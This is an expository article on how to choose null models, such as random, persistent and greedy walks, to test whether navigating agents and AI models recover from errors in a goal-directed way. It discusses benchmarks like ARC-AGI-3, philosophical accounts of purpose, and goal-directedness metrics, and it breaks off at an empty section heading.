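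Repeated corrections are stronger evidence. The probability that a fair walker makes $k$ independent corrections in a row is $(1/2)^k$, which is 1 in 32 for five corrections and 1 in 1,024 for ten. A real agent will probably miss some. If it corrects 6 errors out of 10, a fair walker would do at least as well 38% of the time; if it corrects 60 out of 100, about 3% of the time. The 60% walker reaches the goal much sooner on average than a fair walker, but it would need about a hundred opportunities before its number of corrections clearly distinguished it from one.

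For an agent with a heading, the chance of a correction depends on its position and heading. In the example from the opening section, the agent has walked two cells west and the circle is behind it. Either turn reduces the number of actions needed to reach the circle, so the null agent makes a good next move two-thirds of the time. After that turn, only one of the three actions is good, and the chance falls to one-third. Anyone counting corrections on a grid should therefore calculate the chance separately for each wrong step.

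The count has to include failed runs, because keeping only the successful ones distorts it. A walker that covers the ten-cell line in 16 steps must have taken 13 steps towards the goal and 3 away from it. Even if every step was random, the walker will appear to have made three mistakes and corrected them all. If the researcher discards runs that exceed a step limit, the remaining runs will contain more than the usual share of quick corrections.

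A long series of corrections doesn't guarantee progress. An agent that steps back and forth between two cells corrects every error on its next step. A fair random walker would almost never do this twenty times in a row, yet the agent never reaches the goal.

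## Choosing a fair null model

An agent can reach a goal much faster than the random walker in the 2022 experiment without using the goal to steer. That walker spent two-thirds of its actions turning, so an agent that differed only in turning less often would probably have beaten it. The abilities built into a null model therefore determine what we learn when an agent beats it.

### Six null models

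| Null model | How it moves | What beating it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform walk | Every action is equally likely | The agent picks its actions evenly at random |
| Legal moves only | Every action that has an effect is equally likely | The agent is faster only because it wastes no actions on walls or dead buttons |
| Matched action frequencies | It draws actions at random, in the proportions the agent uses | The agent is faster only because it walks more and turns less |
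| Persistent walk | It tends to keep its last direction | The agent is faster only because it travels in long straight runs |
| Greedy walk | It takes whichever step reduces the straight-line distance to the goal, with occasional random errors | The agent only ever closes the distance |
| Goal-scrambled | The trained model itself, with a false goal | The agent would have ended up in the same place anyway, from habit |

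Restricting the null to legal moves makes little difference on the experiment's grid. If walking into a wall has no effect, a uniform walker on a six-by-six grid faces a wall two-sevenths of the time in the long run. It tries to walk into the wall a third of those times, so it wastes about 10% of its actions, and a walker restricted to legal moves reaches the goal about 10% sooner. The difference is far larger in an environment where most actions do nothing, such as a web page on which only a few spots respond to a click.

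Matching the agent's action frequencies matters more. From a start facing east, the reference route to a target two cells west and two cells south has three turns and four forward steps, so well over half of its actions are steps. For a walker that steps forward with probability $w$ and otherwise turns left or right at random, the mean squared distance from the start in open space grows per action by

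$$\frac{w(1+w)}{1-w}.$$

Suppose a walker steps forward with probability $w$ and otherwise turns left or right with equal probability. On an unbounded grid, its mean squared displacement eventually grows by $w(1+w)/(1-w)$ per action. This rate is 2/3 for the uniform walker, where $w = 1/3$, and 2.4 for a walker with $w = 0.6$, which spreads 3.6 times as fast. Much of this advantage disappears on a six-by-six grid, because the walker with $w = 0.6$ spends 27% of its actions trying to move into walls.

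Persistence alone can make a walker look goal-directed. Take the line of cells from the previous section, with a wall behind cell 0 and the goal at cell $N$. Suppose a walker repeats its last move with probability $r$ and reverses otherwise, except at the wall, where it always turns round. Its average time to the goal is

$$1 + \frac{(N-1) + (1-r)(N-1)^2}{r}.$$

With $r = 1/2$ this is $N^2$, as for the fair walk. With $r = 0.8$, the persistent walker covers ten cells in 32.5 steps on average, while the walker that steps towards the goal 60% of the time needs 38. The persistent walker is faster here even though it ignores the goal. Over a hundred cells the biased walker is faster, needing 488 steps compared with 2,575. The persistent walk is therefore an important control in small environments, which researchers mostly use.

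A greedy walk steers toward the goal without comparing future steps. On a grid without walls, an error-free greedy walk that counts turns as well as steps always takes a shortest route, so the 2022 experiment couldn't have shown that its network did more than reduce its distance to the goal. A greedy null that makes mistakes as often as the agent is still useful there, because it shows how quickly an agent would recover if it only tried to reduce the distance at every step. To show that an agent does more than this, an experimenter needs layouts in which the shortest route first leads away from the goal.

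The goal-scrambled null keeps everything about the agent, including its habits, except the true goal. This matters for agents like the maze network of Mini and colleagues, which sometimes went to the top-right corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. With the cheese in that corner, the network would easily beat any walk that ignored the goal, but comparing it with the goal-scrambled null would reveal the habit.

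In gSCAN, the experimenter could run the null model by keeping the grid the same and naming a different object in the command. To test recovery, the agent should receive this false command at the position it reached by its wrong step. The false goals should lie in various directions, because an agent heading for a false goal beyond the true one may cross the true one. They should also be goals the agent can handle. If the false command merely confuses the agent, it will rarely reach the original goal, and the real runs will look more goal-directed than they are.

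### Failed runs and the decision to stop

Setzler and colleagues left the network's failures out of their comparison, which favours the network. Suppose a random walker gives up once it is 20 actions over the reference length, and the researcher keeps only the runs that reached the goal. By the approximations in the previous section, between 4% and 8% of the runs would remain. Each would be within 20 actions of the reference length, while unlimited random walks exceed it by 250 on average, so a purely random agent would easily pass the 2022 test.

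The network failed too rarely for selection on success to explain its result. Counting its failures, it departed from the reference on about 46% of simple walking commands and still arrived in about 70% of those cases. A random walk would need a limit of roughly 300 actions beyond the reference to arrive that often. Half of these successes by the network were within four actions of the reference length. That is about 35% of all its departures, compared with perhaps 2% of random walks. The 35% is not a recovery rate, because some of those quick arrivals were harmless variants.

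The stopping rule favours the null model. The random walks of Setzler and colleagues ended automatically at the target, whereas the network had to predict a stop signal and failed if it crossed the target and walked on. A random walker that stopped after a long walk, without regard to the target, could be in any of the 36 cells and would be on the target about 3% of the time, averaged over all possible targets. The network stopped on the target 86% of the time. This is good evidence that the network used the target's position, but the comparison of lengths ignores it.

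A fair comparison would score both the model and the random walk under both rules. Under the first-arrival rule, the experimenter ends the model's route when it first reaches the target, as with the random walk. Under the own-stop rule, each random walk gets a length drawn from the model's route lengths and succeeds only if it ends on the target. If the model does much better under the first-arrival rule than under the own-stop rule, it has trouble stopping rather than navigating.

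Most experiments also need a step limit, which leaves some runs unfinished. Suppose a random walk takes 250 actions on average to reach the goal, with exponentially distributed arrival times, and every run ends after 100 actions. About a third of the runs arrive. If the researcher drops the rest, the average length is 47 actions. Counting each unfinished run as 100 actions gives an average of 82, which is usable if the agent and the null model have the same limit. Dividing the total number of actions in all runs by the number of arrivals recovers the true mean of 250, but this works only because the chance of arriving is the same at every action. An agent stuck in a loop has no chance of arriving, so its arrival time has no meaningful average.

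It is safer to plot the share of runs that have reached the goal after each action, for both the agent and the null. An unfinished run then counts as taking longer than the limit, just as a patient still alive when a medical trial ends counts as surviving longer than the trial. The median arrival time is also safe if more than half of the runs reach the goal. The researcher should fix the limit before seeing any results and start the agent and the null from the same states.

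Some benchmarks combine arrival and speed in a single score. On a set of mazes called AGI Maze, *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) gives an unsolved target zero and a solved one $100 \times \min\{1, (0.7m/a)^2\}$, where $m$ is the maximum number of steps and $a$ is the number the agent used. This removes the selection on success, because failures stay in the average. It also makes the score depend heavily on the step limit, dropping from 49 for an agent that arrives on its last permitted step to zero for one that needed one more.

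### Search efficiency as a score

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, turn the comparison with a random walk into a general measure of intelligence, which they want to apply to cells and tissues as well as to animals with brains. They call it search efficiency and define it as

$$K = \log_{10} \frac{\tau_{\text{blind}}}{\tau_{\text{agent}}},$$

where $\tau_{\text{blind}}$ is the average cost of reaching the goal by a random walk and $\tau_{\text{agent}}$ is the agent's average cost. The cost can be steps, time or energy. An agent no better than chance has a $K$ of 0, and each additional unit means a tenfold saving.

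One of Chis-Ciure and Levin's examples is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that crawls towards a chemical signal. It has to cover about ten cell lengths, or 100 micrometres. They estimate the time for a blind search as $L^2/D$, where $L$ is the distance and $D$ measures how fast the cells spread when they move at random. Published measurements put $D$ at 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute, so the blind search takes between 15,000 and 20,000 seconds. They estimate that a cell following the signal takes about 100 seconds. The blind search therefore takes 150 to 200 times as long, which gives a $K$ between 2.18 and 2.30.

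The score depends on the null. Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge this, writing that $K$ "is only as good as the null model". They require the random walk to have the same legal moves and costs as the agent, which corresponds to the legal-moves null above. For the amoeba, the remaining choices matter little. Using another standard formula, $L^2/2D$, halves the blind time and lowers $K$ by only 0.3.

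The choice matters far more in their other example, a flatworm that regrows its head in a toxic barium solution. They assume that the worm has to find the right combination of ten genes out of about 2,700, which gives a $K$ of about 21. They call ten a conservative assumption, but assuming five instead would reduce $K$ to a little under 9, a drop of twelve orders of magnitude in the worm's score.

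$K$ also doesn't show where an advantage comes from. On the ten-cell line, the persistent walker that ignores the goal has a $K$ of 0.49, while the walker that steps towards the goal 60% of the time has a $K$ of 0.42. Failed runs are also a problem, because an agent that sometimes fails to reach the goal has no finite average cost. For the 2022 network, we could calculate $K$ only by leaving out its failures or setting a step limit.

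### When a random walk explained the data

In research on human memory, a random walk reproduced behaviour that psychologists had attributed to a strategy. Hills, Jones and Todd (2012) asked 141 people to name as many animals as they could in three minutes. People tend to name animals in clusters, such as pets and then African animals, with longer pauses between clusters. Hills and colleagues compared this to an animal feeding in patches. According to optimal foraging theory, a forager should leave a patch when its rate of finding food there falls to the average rate for the whole environment.

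The pauses fitted this prediction. The last word before a switch took about as long as the person's average word, the first word of a new cluster took longer, and the second was much quicker. People who left clusters too early or too late by this standard named fewer animals. Hills and colleagues also tested a random walk, which moved between animals according to how similar their names were in a model of word meaning trained on text. The random walk fitted the data worse than their two-stage foraging model.

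Abbott, Austerweil and Griffiths (2015), in *Random Walks on Semantic Networks Can Resemble Optimal Foraging*, ran a random walk on a different representation of memory. Their network linked 5,018 words using the associations people named when they heard a word. The walk began at "animal" and followed links at random, and the number of steps between one new animal and the next represented the pause. In 141 simulated walks, the first animal of a cluster came slowly and the second quickly. The pause before a switch did not differ significantly from the average in at least 138 of the walks, and walks that departed further from the foraging rule found fewer animals. The walks had no rule for when to leave a cluster. Related animals are close together in the network, so a random walk tends to stay among them for a while before leaving.

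Jones, Hills and Todd replied later in 2015 that the comparison was unfair, because the association network records the results of people searching their memories. Saying "cat" in response to "dog" is much the same task as saying "cat" after "dog" in a list of animals. The network may therefore already contain some of the search process, and if it does, even a very simple walk over it will look like human search.

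Abbott and colleagues had tried a minimal version that partly answers this objection. It ignored individual associations and used only the clusters, moving mostly within a cluster and occasionally to another, and it produced the same pattern of pauses. But they took the rate of leaving clusters from the association network, and the clusters appear to be the same categories that the analysis uses to identify a switch, so the objection still has some force. The pauses alone probably can't settle whether people follow a foraging strategy, but they do show that rejecting a random walk on one map is little evidence against random walks on another.

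A null model for a trained agent can go wrong in the same way. If an experimenter matches the agent's action frequencies separately in each cell, using runs towards a single goal, the null model will usually turn right wherever the agent usually turned right to reach that goal. It will then recover from errors about as well as the agent does, even though it was supposed to lack that ability. Matching the agent's overall action frequencies, pooled over many goals, avoids this.

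### Random play in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation released three games in July 2025 and ran a competition for agents. It concluded in *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) that some of the games were "too friendly to random search".

| Preview agent | Type, in ARC Prize's terms | Levels completed | Actions | Score |
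|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Smart random | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | Smart random | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Smart random | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| GuidedRandomAgent | Smart random | 11 | 39,881 | 2.24% |
| Fluxonian | Language model with a purpose-built command language | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |

The winner, StochasticGoose, used a small network to predict which actions would change the screen. In one game it made nearly 350 clicks without any result before it learned which spots responded. The agent is close to a legal-moves null that has to learn which moves are legal. It completed more levels than any other entry, using about 14,000 actions per level. The score depends on how many actions each level takes, so Fluxonian scored higher than Blind Squirrel despite completing fewer than half as many levels.

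The foundation then screened new games against random play. According to its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a first test runs random actions for up to 50,000 steps and checks that they complete no level. A second test runs them for 1,000,000 steps and checks that they complete no level after the introductory one. Another program maps the states a player can reach and calculates or bounds the chance that random play wins, which the foundation limited to 1 in 10,000. Introductory levels can be easier, and in one of the preview games, random play wins the first level exactly once in 355 attempts.

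These limits are about equally strict. If an attempt lasts 100 steps, a million steps contain 10,000 attempts, and random play would win a level at the limit about once on average. But the screening uses uninformed random play, so it is weaker evidence of how well an agent would do if it first learned which actions have any effect.

The scoring also limits how much credit random search can earn. For each completed level, the agent's score is based on $(h/a)^2$, where $a$ is the number of actions it took and $h$ is a human baseline, with a cap for agents that are much faster than people. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% of the credit, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels have more weight, and uncompleted levels score zero.

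For cost reasons, the foundation stops an agent after five times the median human number of actions. The limit does little harm here, because an agent that slow would get only about 4% of the credit. Restarting doesn't help an agent hide its failures, because a reset counts as an action (*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, 2026).

The human baseline is also a choice. At launch in March 2026, it was the second-best result among ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By April, the foundation had changed it to roughly the median result among players who completed the level. The leading models scored below 1% under either baseline.

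Scores on ARC-AGI-3 improved very quickly. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the standard test software, which lets a model keep notes between moves. It scored 99.9% with software that also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next. It used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, lists the scores as of early December.

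| Model | Standard software | With preserved reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not listed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Smaller systems that run offline have also moved away from random search. The winner of the 2026 competition scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another highly ranked entry, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. This entry tested guesses about a game's rules with short batches of actions and kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses.

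Random play can't explain scores like these, since it fails to beat the later levels even in a million steps. But the scores count total actions, so they don't measure how often an agent recovered from a wrong step. Extra actions aren't always mistakes, because a player who doesn't yet know the goal has good reason to take a longer route, for example to find out what a button does.

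## When getting back on course counts as goal-directed

Suppose an agent gets back on course more often and sooner than every null model that researchers have tried. It is tempting to conclude that the agent worked out a new route after its mistake. That conclusion takes four steps:

1. The agent recovers from wrong steps better than chance.
2. So its actions depend on where the goal is.
3. So it is goal-directed.
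4. So it plans.

If an agent beats a good null model, that is fair evidence that its actions depend on the goal, and moving the goal tests this directly. Whether such an agent is goal-directed depends on the definition, which philosophers have debated since the 1940s. Under any of the definitions below, this evidence doesn't imply that the agent plans.

### From beating chance to using the goal

An agent's actions depend on the goal's position if moving the goal, and changing nothing else, changes the probability of at least one action. The persistent walker and the corner-seeking maze network can both beat a random walk through habit alone, so beating one does not show that an agent's actions depend on where the goal is. Researchers can add a null model for each habit they think of, but there may always be another they haven't tested.

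Moving the goal is a better way to test whether recovery is goal-directed. An agent that ignores the goal has the same action probabilities wherever the goal is, however elaborate its habits are. So if the probabilities change when only the goal moves, the agent is taking the goal into account. The change must also help the agent reach the goal, because an agent that avoided the goal would respond to its position too.

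Arghal and colleagues ran a related check on the language model GPT-OSS-20B by swapping the start and the goal on each grid, which made no statistically significant difference to its performance. This is weaker evidence against habit than it sounds, because if the goals already lay in random directions, a habit of heading right would help on about half the grids both before and after the swap, and the average would hardly change. Checking whether the model does equally well with goals in every direction would be more informative.

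An agent's behaviour can also depend on both the goal and something irrelevant. Arghal and colleagues put a key in another of their grids, with no door for it to open. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key, so its wrong steps weren't random errors in pursuing one goal. It still reached the real goal in 98.9% of runs, and looking only at its recoveries would not have revealed the key's influence.

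### Feedback, plasticity and persistence

The modern form of the idea that a machine can have a purpose comes from *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which classifies behaviour by what an outside observer can see. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, such as contact with another object. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its hands move in an orderly way without heading towards a final condition.

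In their terms, purposeful behaviour involves feedback if the remaining error controls the movement while it is under way. A frog's strike at a fly is too quick for this, so it is purposeful without feedback. The open-loop gSCAN baseline also lacks this feedback, and Recursive Decoding makes the network more like the torpedo.

Rosenblueth and colleagues then separate feedback that involves prediction from feedback that does not. An amoeba follows a moving source without anticipating its path, while a cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse will be. Both count as purposeful, so in this 1943 account, behaviour can already be goal-directed without planning.

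Feedback doesn't guarantee success either. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that follows a moving light but turns too far each time. Each overshoot leads to a stronger correction the other way, so the swings grow until the machine misses the light altogether. They compare this to a patient with a damaged cerebellum, whose hand shakes more and more as the patient lifts a glass of water to drink.

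The philosopher Ernest Nagel based his account of goal-directedness on two features of behaviour, plasticity and persistence, which Tugby (2024) defines in *The property of goal-directedness*. A system is plastic if it reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different paths. It is persistent if, within some range of disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome, it makes compensating changes that keep it on course.

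On a small enclosed grid, recovery from a wrong step can count as persistence only if the outcome includes a time limit, such as reaching the circle within 20 actions. Given unlimited time, even a random walker almost always reaches the circle. A wrong step can't prevent that outcome, so it doesn't count as a disturbance and there is nothing to compensate for.

Nagel used persistence to exclude some behaviour that looks purposeful. According to *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (Suppes, 2012), Nagel argued that the knee-jerk reflex is not goal-directed, even though a built-in program controls it, because the leg does not adjust if something gets in its way. An agent that recites a memorised list of moves is not goal-directed for the same reason.

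### A marble, a thermostat and a bacterium

A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from wherever somebody releases it and rolls back after a push, so it seems both plastic and persistent, but few people would say that it has a goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues can exclude it as passive, since its energy comes from whoever lifted or pushed it. Suppes explains that Nagel excluded such cases by requiring the relevant variables to be independent, meaning that no known law of nature ties one to the other. The marble fails this requirement because its position in the bowl fixes the force that pulls it back. A room with a thermostat meets it because the laws of physics allow the room to be cold while the heater is off. The heater responds to the cold only because somebody connected the two.

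One could object that the temperature determines what the heater does in a working thermostat. Cutting the wire breaks that link, but flattening the bowl would break the marble's link too. Nagel accepted that the independence condition is relative to the laws we know, which makes it an awkward basis for sharply distinguishing systems with goals from systems without them.

Dynamical systems theory offers a definition of goal-directedness that avoids drawing a line between a marble in a bowl and a thermostat. An attractor is a set of states towards which a system tends from a wider range of starting states, called its basin of attraction. If a system is goal-directed whenever it has a small attractor with a large basin, the marble and the thermostat both qualify. Moving billiard balls do not, since nudging one changes where they all come to rest. Systems that qualify still differ by degree.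 A robot that carries the marble to the bottom can get past a barrier that would stop the marble alone, and a thermostat can be given a new target by turning a dial, whereas the marble would need a new bowl. However, the definition is very permissive, since it also includes a metal bar that is hot at one end and tends towards an even temperature.

The bacterium *E. coli* is a useful test case because it finds food by a biased random walk. It swims fairly straight for about a second, tumbles on the spot, and sets off in a new, largely random direction. It cannot steer towards food, but it compares the concentration of an attractive chemical over the last second or so with the concentration a few seconds earlier, and tumbles less often while the concentration is rising. Its runs towards food therefore last longer. If a bacterium moved along a line and its runs towards food lasted one and a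 half times as long as its runs away, it would spend 60% of its swimming time moving towards food.

The bacterium satisfies Rosenblueth and colleagues' definition, because signals from the food modify its behaviour as it swims. It also reaches the food from many starting points and after being knocked off course, so it seems to satisfy Nagel's. An agent can therefore choose every new direction at random and still be goal-directed, as long as the goal affects how long it keeps moving in each direction.

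The bacterium's goal is less clear. In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) argue that markers for a goal, rather than the goal itself, start and stop goal-directed actions in living things. *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot feed on because they act on the same sensors as food. The marker and the goal usually occur together, so an experimenter has to separate them to learn which one the bacterium follows.

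Accounts based on success also have trouble with failure. Tugby discusses the philosopher Israel Scheffler's example of a cat crouching in front of a hole from which no mouse ever comes. An observer has no successful chase from which to infer the cat's goal, and the crouching would fit a cat waiting for a bird equally well. One repair is to appeal to what the cat would have done if a mouse had appeared, which is chase it. Tugby argues that the obvious versions of this repair either have counterexamples or become empty, and considers treating goal-directedness as a disposition in its own right, like fragility. With a trained network, though, an experimenter can create the missing situation and see what the network does. A network that never reaches the circle may still turn towards it each time the circle moves, which would be good evidence that it is trying and failing.

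### Why a recovery does not require a plan

In a five-by-five grid, with cells written as (column, row), the agent is at (1,3), the target is at (4,3), and there are walls at (3,2), (3,3) and (3,4). To keep the arithmetic simple, this agent has no heading and moves one cell up, down, left or right. The table shows the length of the shortest route from each cell to the target.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
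|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Row 2 | 6 | 5 | wall | 1 | 2 |
| Row 3 | 7 (start) | 6 | wall | 0 (target) | 1 |
| Row 4 | 6 | 5 | wall | 1 | 2 |
| Row 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

One shortest route goes right once, up twice, right twice and down twice, which takes 7 steps. A greedy walker moves right to (2,3) and gets stuck. The wall is in front of it, and a step up or down would increase its straight-line distance to the target from 2 to about 2.24.

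Random errors eventually free the greedy walker, but slowly. If it makes one move in ten in a random direction, and otherwise stays put when no step brings it closer, it takes about 1,540 steps on average to reach the target from the start. A walker that chooses all its moves at random takes about 108. The greedy walker is about fourteen times slower even though it uses the target's position on almost every move, so failing to beat chance doesn't show that an agent ignores its goal.

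Suppose every open cell has an arrow pointing to a neighbouring cell with a lower number, and the agent follows the arrows. It takes a shortest route from anywhere on the grid. If somebody pushes it from (2,1) back to (1,1), it follows the arrow there and arrives after 9 moves, counting the push. The agent has no record of the push, no signal that anything went wrong, and no representation of any step beyond the next one. Any closed-loop agent that receives only the present grid, such as the network in Recursive Decoding, likewise has no record of its mistakes.

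Working out the arrows took planning, but that planning was finished before the agent started walking. Similarly, training can search through many routes and produce a network that only reacts, whereas a planner compares future steps while it is acting.

A better objection is that no network could store enough arrows. A five-by-five grid has 1,062,600 combinations of agent, target and wall positions with exactly three walls, and about 5 billion with any number of walls. A network that finds its way through layouts it has never seen must be computing something, which may be planning.

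But a simple local rule may be enough. Suppose an agent heads for the target and, when a wall blocks it, turns left and keeps the wall on its right until it has gone round. It only has to remember its heading and that it is following a wall. On the grid above, it takes 7 steps, the same as a planner. To tell them apart, an experimenter could add a wall at (3,1). A planner would go down at (2,3) and still arrive in 7 steps, while the wall-follower would first go up into the closed corner.

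### Tests that separate the explanations

An experimenter can distinguish most of these agents by combining three tests: moving the goal, using a layout in which the agent must step away from the goal to reach it, and comparing how the agent behaves in the same state when it arrived there with and without a mistake.

| Agent | The goal moves | The agent must step away from the goal | Same state, after a mistake |
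|---|---|---|---|
| Habit that ignores the goal | Carries on as before | Succeeds only if the habit suits the layout | No change, unless the habit depends on recent moves |
| Greedy walker | Heads for the new spot | Gets stuck | No change |
| Arrows for one goal | Heads for the old spot | Finds the way | No change |
| Arrows for every goal | Heads for the new spot | Finds the way | No change |
| Bacterium | Heads for the new source | Gets through only by chance | Can change |
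| Planner using the present state | Heads for the new spot | Finds the way | No change |

Some of the new goal positions should turn the wrong step into a good one, as in the example of the circle that jumps west. This will reveal an agent that merely undoes its last move.

A task with a locked door can test whether an agent will leave the direct route. Arghal and colleagues blocked the way to the goal with a door and placed the key elsewhere on the grid. Their model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. This rules out a walker that only heads for the goal, but one that heads first for the key and then for the goal might do just as well. The model was also drawn to useless keys, which makes that explanation harder to dismiss.

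Comparing the same state with and without a mistake takes more data. An experimenter needs about 350 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 60% to 70% in how often the agent chooses some action. The two histories should also contain the same recent moves, since a language model may repeat a move because it appears in its input. The experimenter can do this by changing where the goal was when the agent made those moves, so that they were mistakes in one set of runs and correct in the other. The goal then has to be in the same place in both sets when the comparison begins.

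Even a clear difference wouldn't be evidence of planning. A bacterium that has been swimming towards food for several seconds will keep going longer than one that was swimming away and has just turned round, even if both are in the same place and facing the same way. A bacterium retains a trace of its recent past, which might count as a very basic error signal, but it doesn't compare possible future routes.

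The planner and the agent with arrows for every goal have identical entries in the table, so telling them apart requires tests on unfamiliar layouts or evidence from inside the network.

### Two ways to put a number on it

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. They compare how well two models predict an agent's actions. One model assumes that the agent pursues a stated goal more or less consistently, and the other that it acts at random. When the agent can see the full state and has $n$ possible actions, their measure is

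$$\mathrm{MEG}(\pi) = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{n}\right)\right].$$

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. The policy $\pi_\beta$ pursues the goal with consistency $\beta$ and is otherwise as random as possible. At $\beta = 0$ it is completely random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the best possible policy.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting model gives that move a probability of 80%. The model's average log probability for the mouse's moves is $-0.50$, compared with $-0.69$ for random guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores zero.

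The score can be read as the average evidence per choice that the mouse is goal-directed. A mouse that goes the right way 60% of the time scores only 0.02. The 80% mouse's behaviour will typically be 20 times as likely under the goal-directed model as under the random one after about 16 choices, while the 60% mouse needs about 150. MacDermott and colleagues also found that an optimal agent's score fell as they enlarged the goal region on a grid, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

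Two properties of the measure matter for recovery. First, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because $\beta$ can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who objects to this could give worse-than-random behaviour a negative sign. Second, the measure averages over the states that the agent normally visits, so if an agent rarely makes mistakes, its behaviour after them hardly affects the score. Such an agent could score highly even if it were unable to get back on course. To measure recovery, an experimenter would have to start the runs in positions that follow a wrong step.

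A low score may also mean that the agent lacks the ability to do better. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to remove this ambiguity by asking how fully a model uses the abilities it has. They define

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{agent}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{capable}} - R_{\text{random}}},$$

where each $R$ is an average result. $R_{\text{agent}}$ comes from the model itself, $R_{\text{random}}$ from uniformly random choices, and $R_{\text{capable}}$ from a simulated agent that makes full use of the model's abilities. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. If random choices give 15 cm on average, the model's towers average 16.5 cm, and its measured skill at judging blocks would allow 17 cm, the model scores 0.75.

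Everitt and colleagues measured each ability in a separate, simpler task. Most models could estimate the height of a block reasonably well when that was all they had to do, but did much worse when it was part of building a tower, often because they took too few measurements. Most of the models, which dated from early 2025 or before, did not make full use of their abilities.

Some of the tasks involve recovery. In one, the software replaces the model's action with a random one 20% of the time, so the model has to deal with wrong steps it did not choose. But the overall score combines recovery with planning and arithmetic. Another task comes closer to everyday persistence. A tower of 15 blocks collapses while the model is building it, and the researchers observe whether the model starts again or gives up.

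As in the grid experiment, a model can beat the random baseline with very little skill. Everitt and colleagues also excluded runs that the model did not finish within a step limit, usually about 100 steps. They say this happened only occasionally with the smaller models and rarely with the larger ones, so the exclusions probably had little effect here, but they would matter more in a study of recovery.

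### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that none of these measures captures an objective property of the agent. In their view, a score describes how well a particular formal model fits the agent, and a different model could fit equally well. Nagel raised a similar doubt in a 1961 passage that Suppes quotes. He left open whether the distinction between goal-directed and other systems always has an objective basis, since the same system may be classed either way depending on the observer's assumptions.

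Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a mouse in a maze with no cheese, where random wandering is as optimal as any other strategy. The mouse scores zero on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, because nothing it does affects whether it gets cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in that maze, so all behaviour there counts as equally goal-directed. This is a problem only if we take zero to mean that the mouse has no goal. MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as evidence, and a maze without cheese provides none. Similarly, on the first move on the walled grid above, up, down and right all shorten the route, so the agent's choice among them is little evidence of whether it is heading for the target.

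Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat, and each description can be refined further. The same is true of a network that walks to a red circle. An experimenter can distinguish any two of these goals by building a grid where they lead to different places, as when the maze network could go to either the cheese or the corner. But no finite set of experiments can rule out every alternative. Concluding that the network follows the circle and not the corner is therefore safer than claiming to know its exact goal.

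Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside an agent will show whether its behaviour is goal-directed, because different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify the task from a network's weights. The classifier did no better than chance. This is a reason to distrust general-purpose goal detectors that use raw weights, but it is less of a problem for researchers who study one network closely and change its activations to see what happens, as with the maze network that followed an edited cheese signal.

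Other agents complicate the behavioural tests. If two mice compete for one piece of cheese, a step away from it may be a mistake or a bluff, and an observer can't tell which without a theory of what each mouse expects the other to do. This problem doesn't arise on a grid with a single agent. Even if two observers disagree about whether a network there has a goal, they can move the circle after a wrong step and agree on whether the network changes course.

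## Forced detours in a transformer that navigates Manhattan

In a detour test, researchers keep the goal fixed, force the agent to take steps it did not choose, and see whether it still arrives. The test works even on an agent that rarely makes mistakes of its own, and the researchers control how many wrong steps it takes.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues ran this test on transformers that give driving directions for Manhattan. Most of the models failed after very few detours, and even the best one failed about half the time when the detours were frequent and adversarial. They concluded that none of the models had learned a coherent street map. In September 2026, a second team examined the internals of the best model and found an accurate map and a representation of the direction to the destination.

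### Three sets of routes

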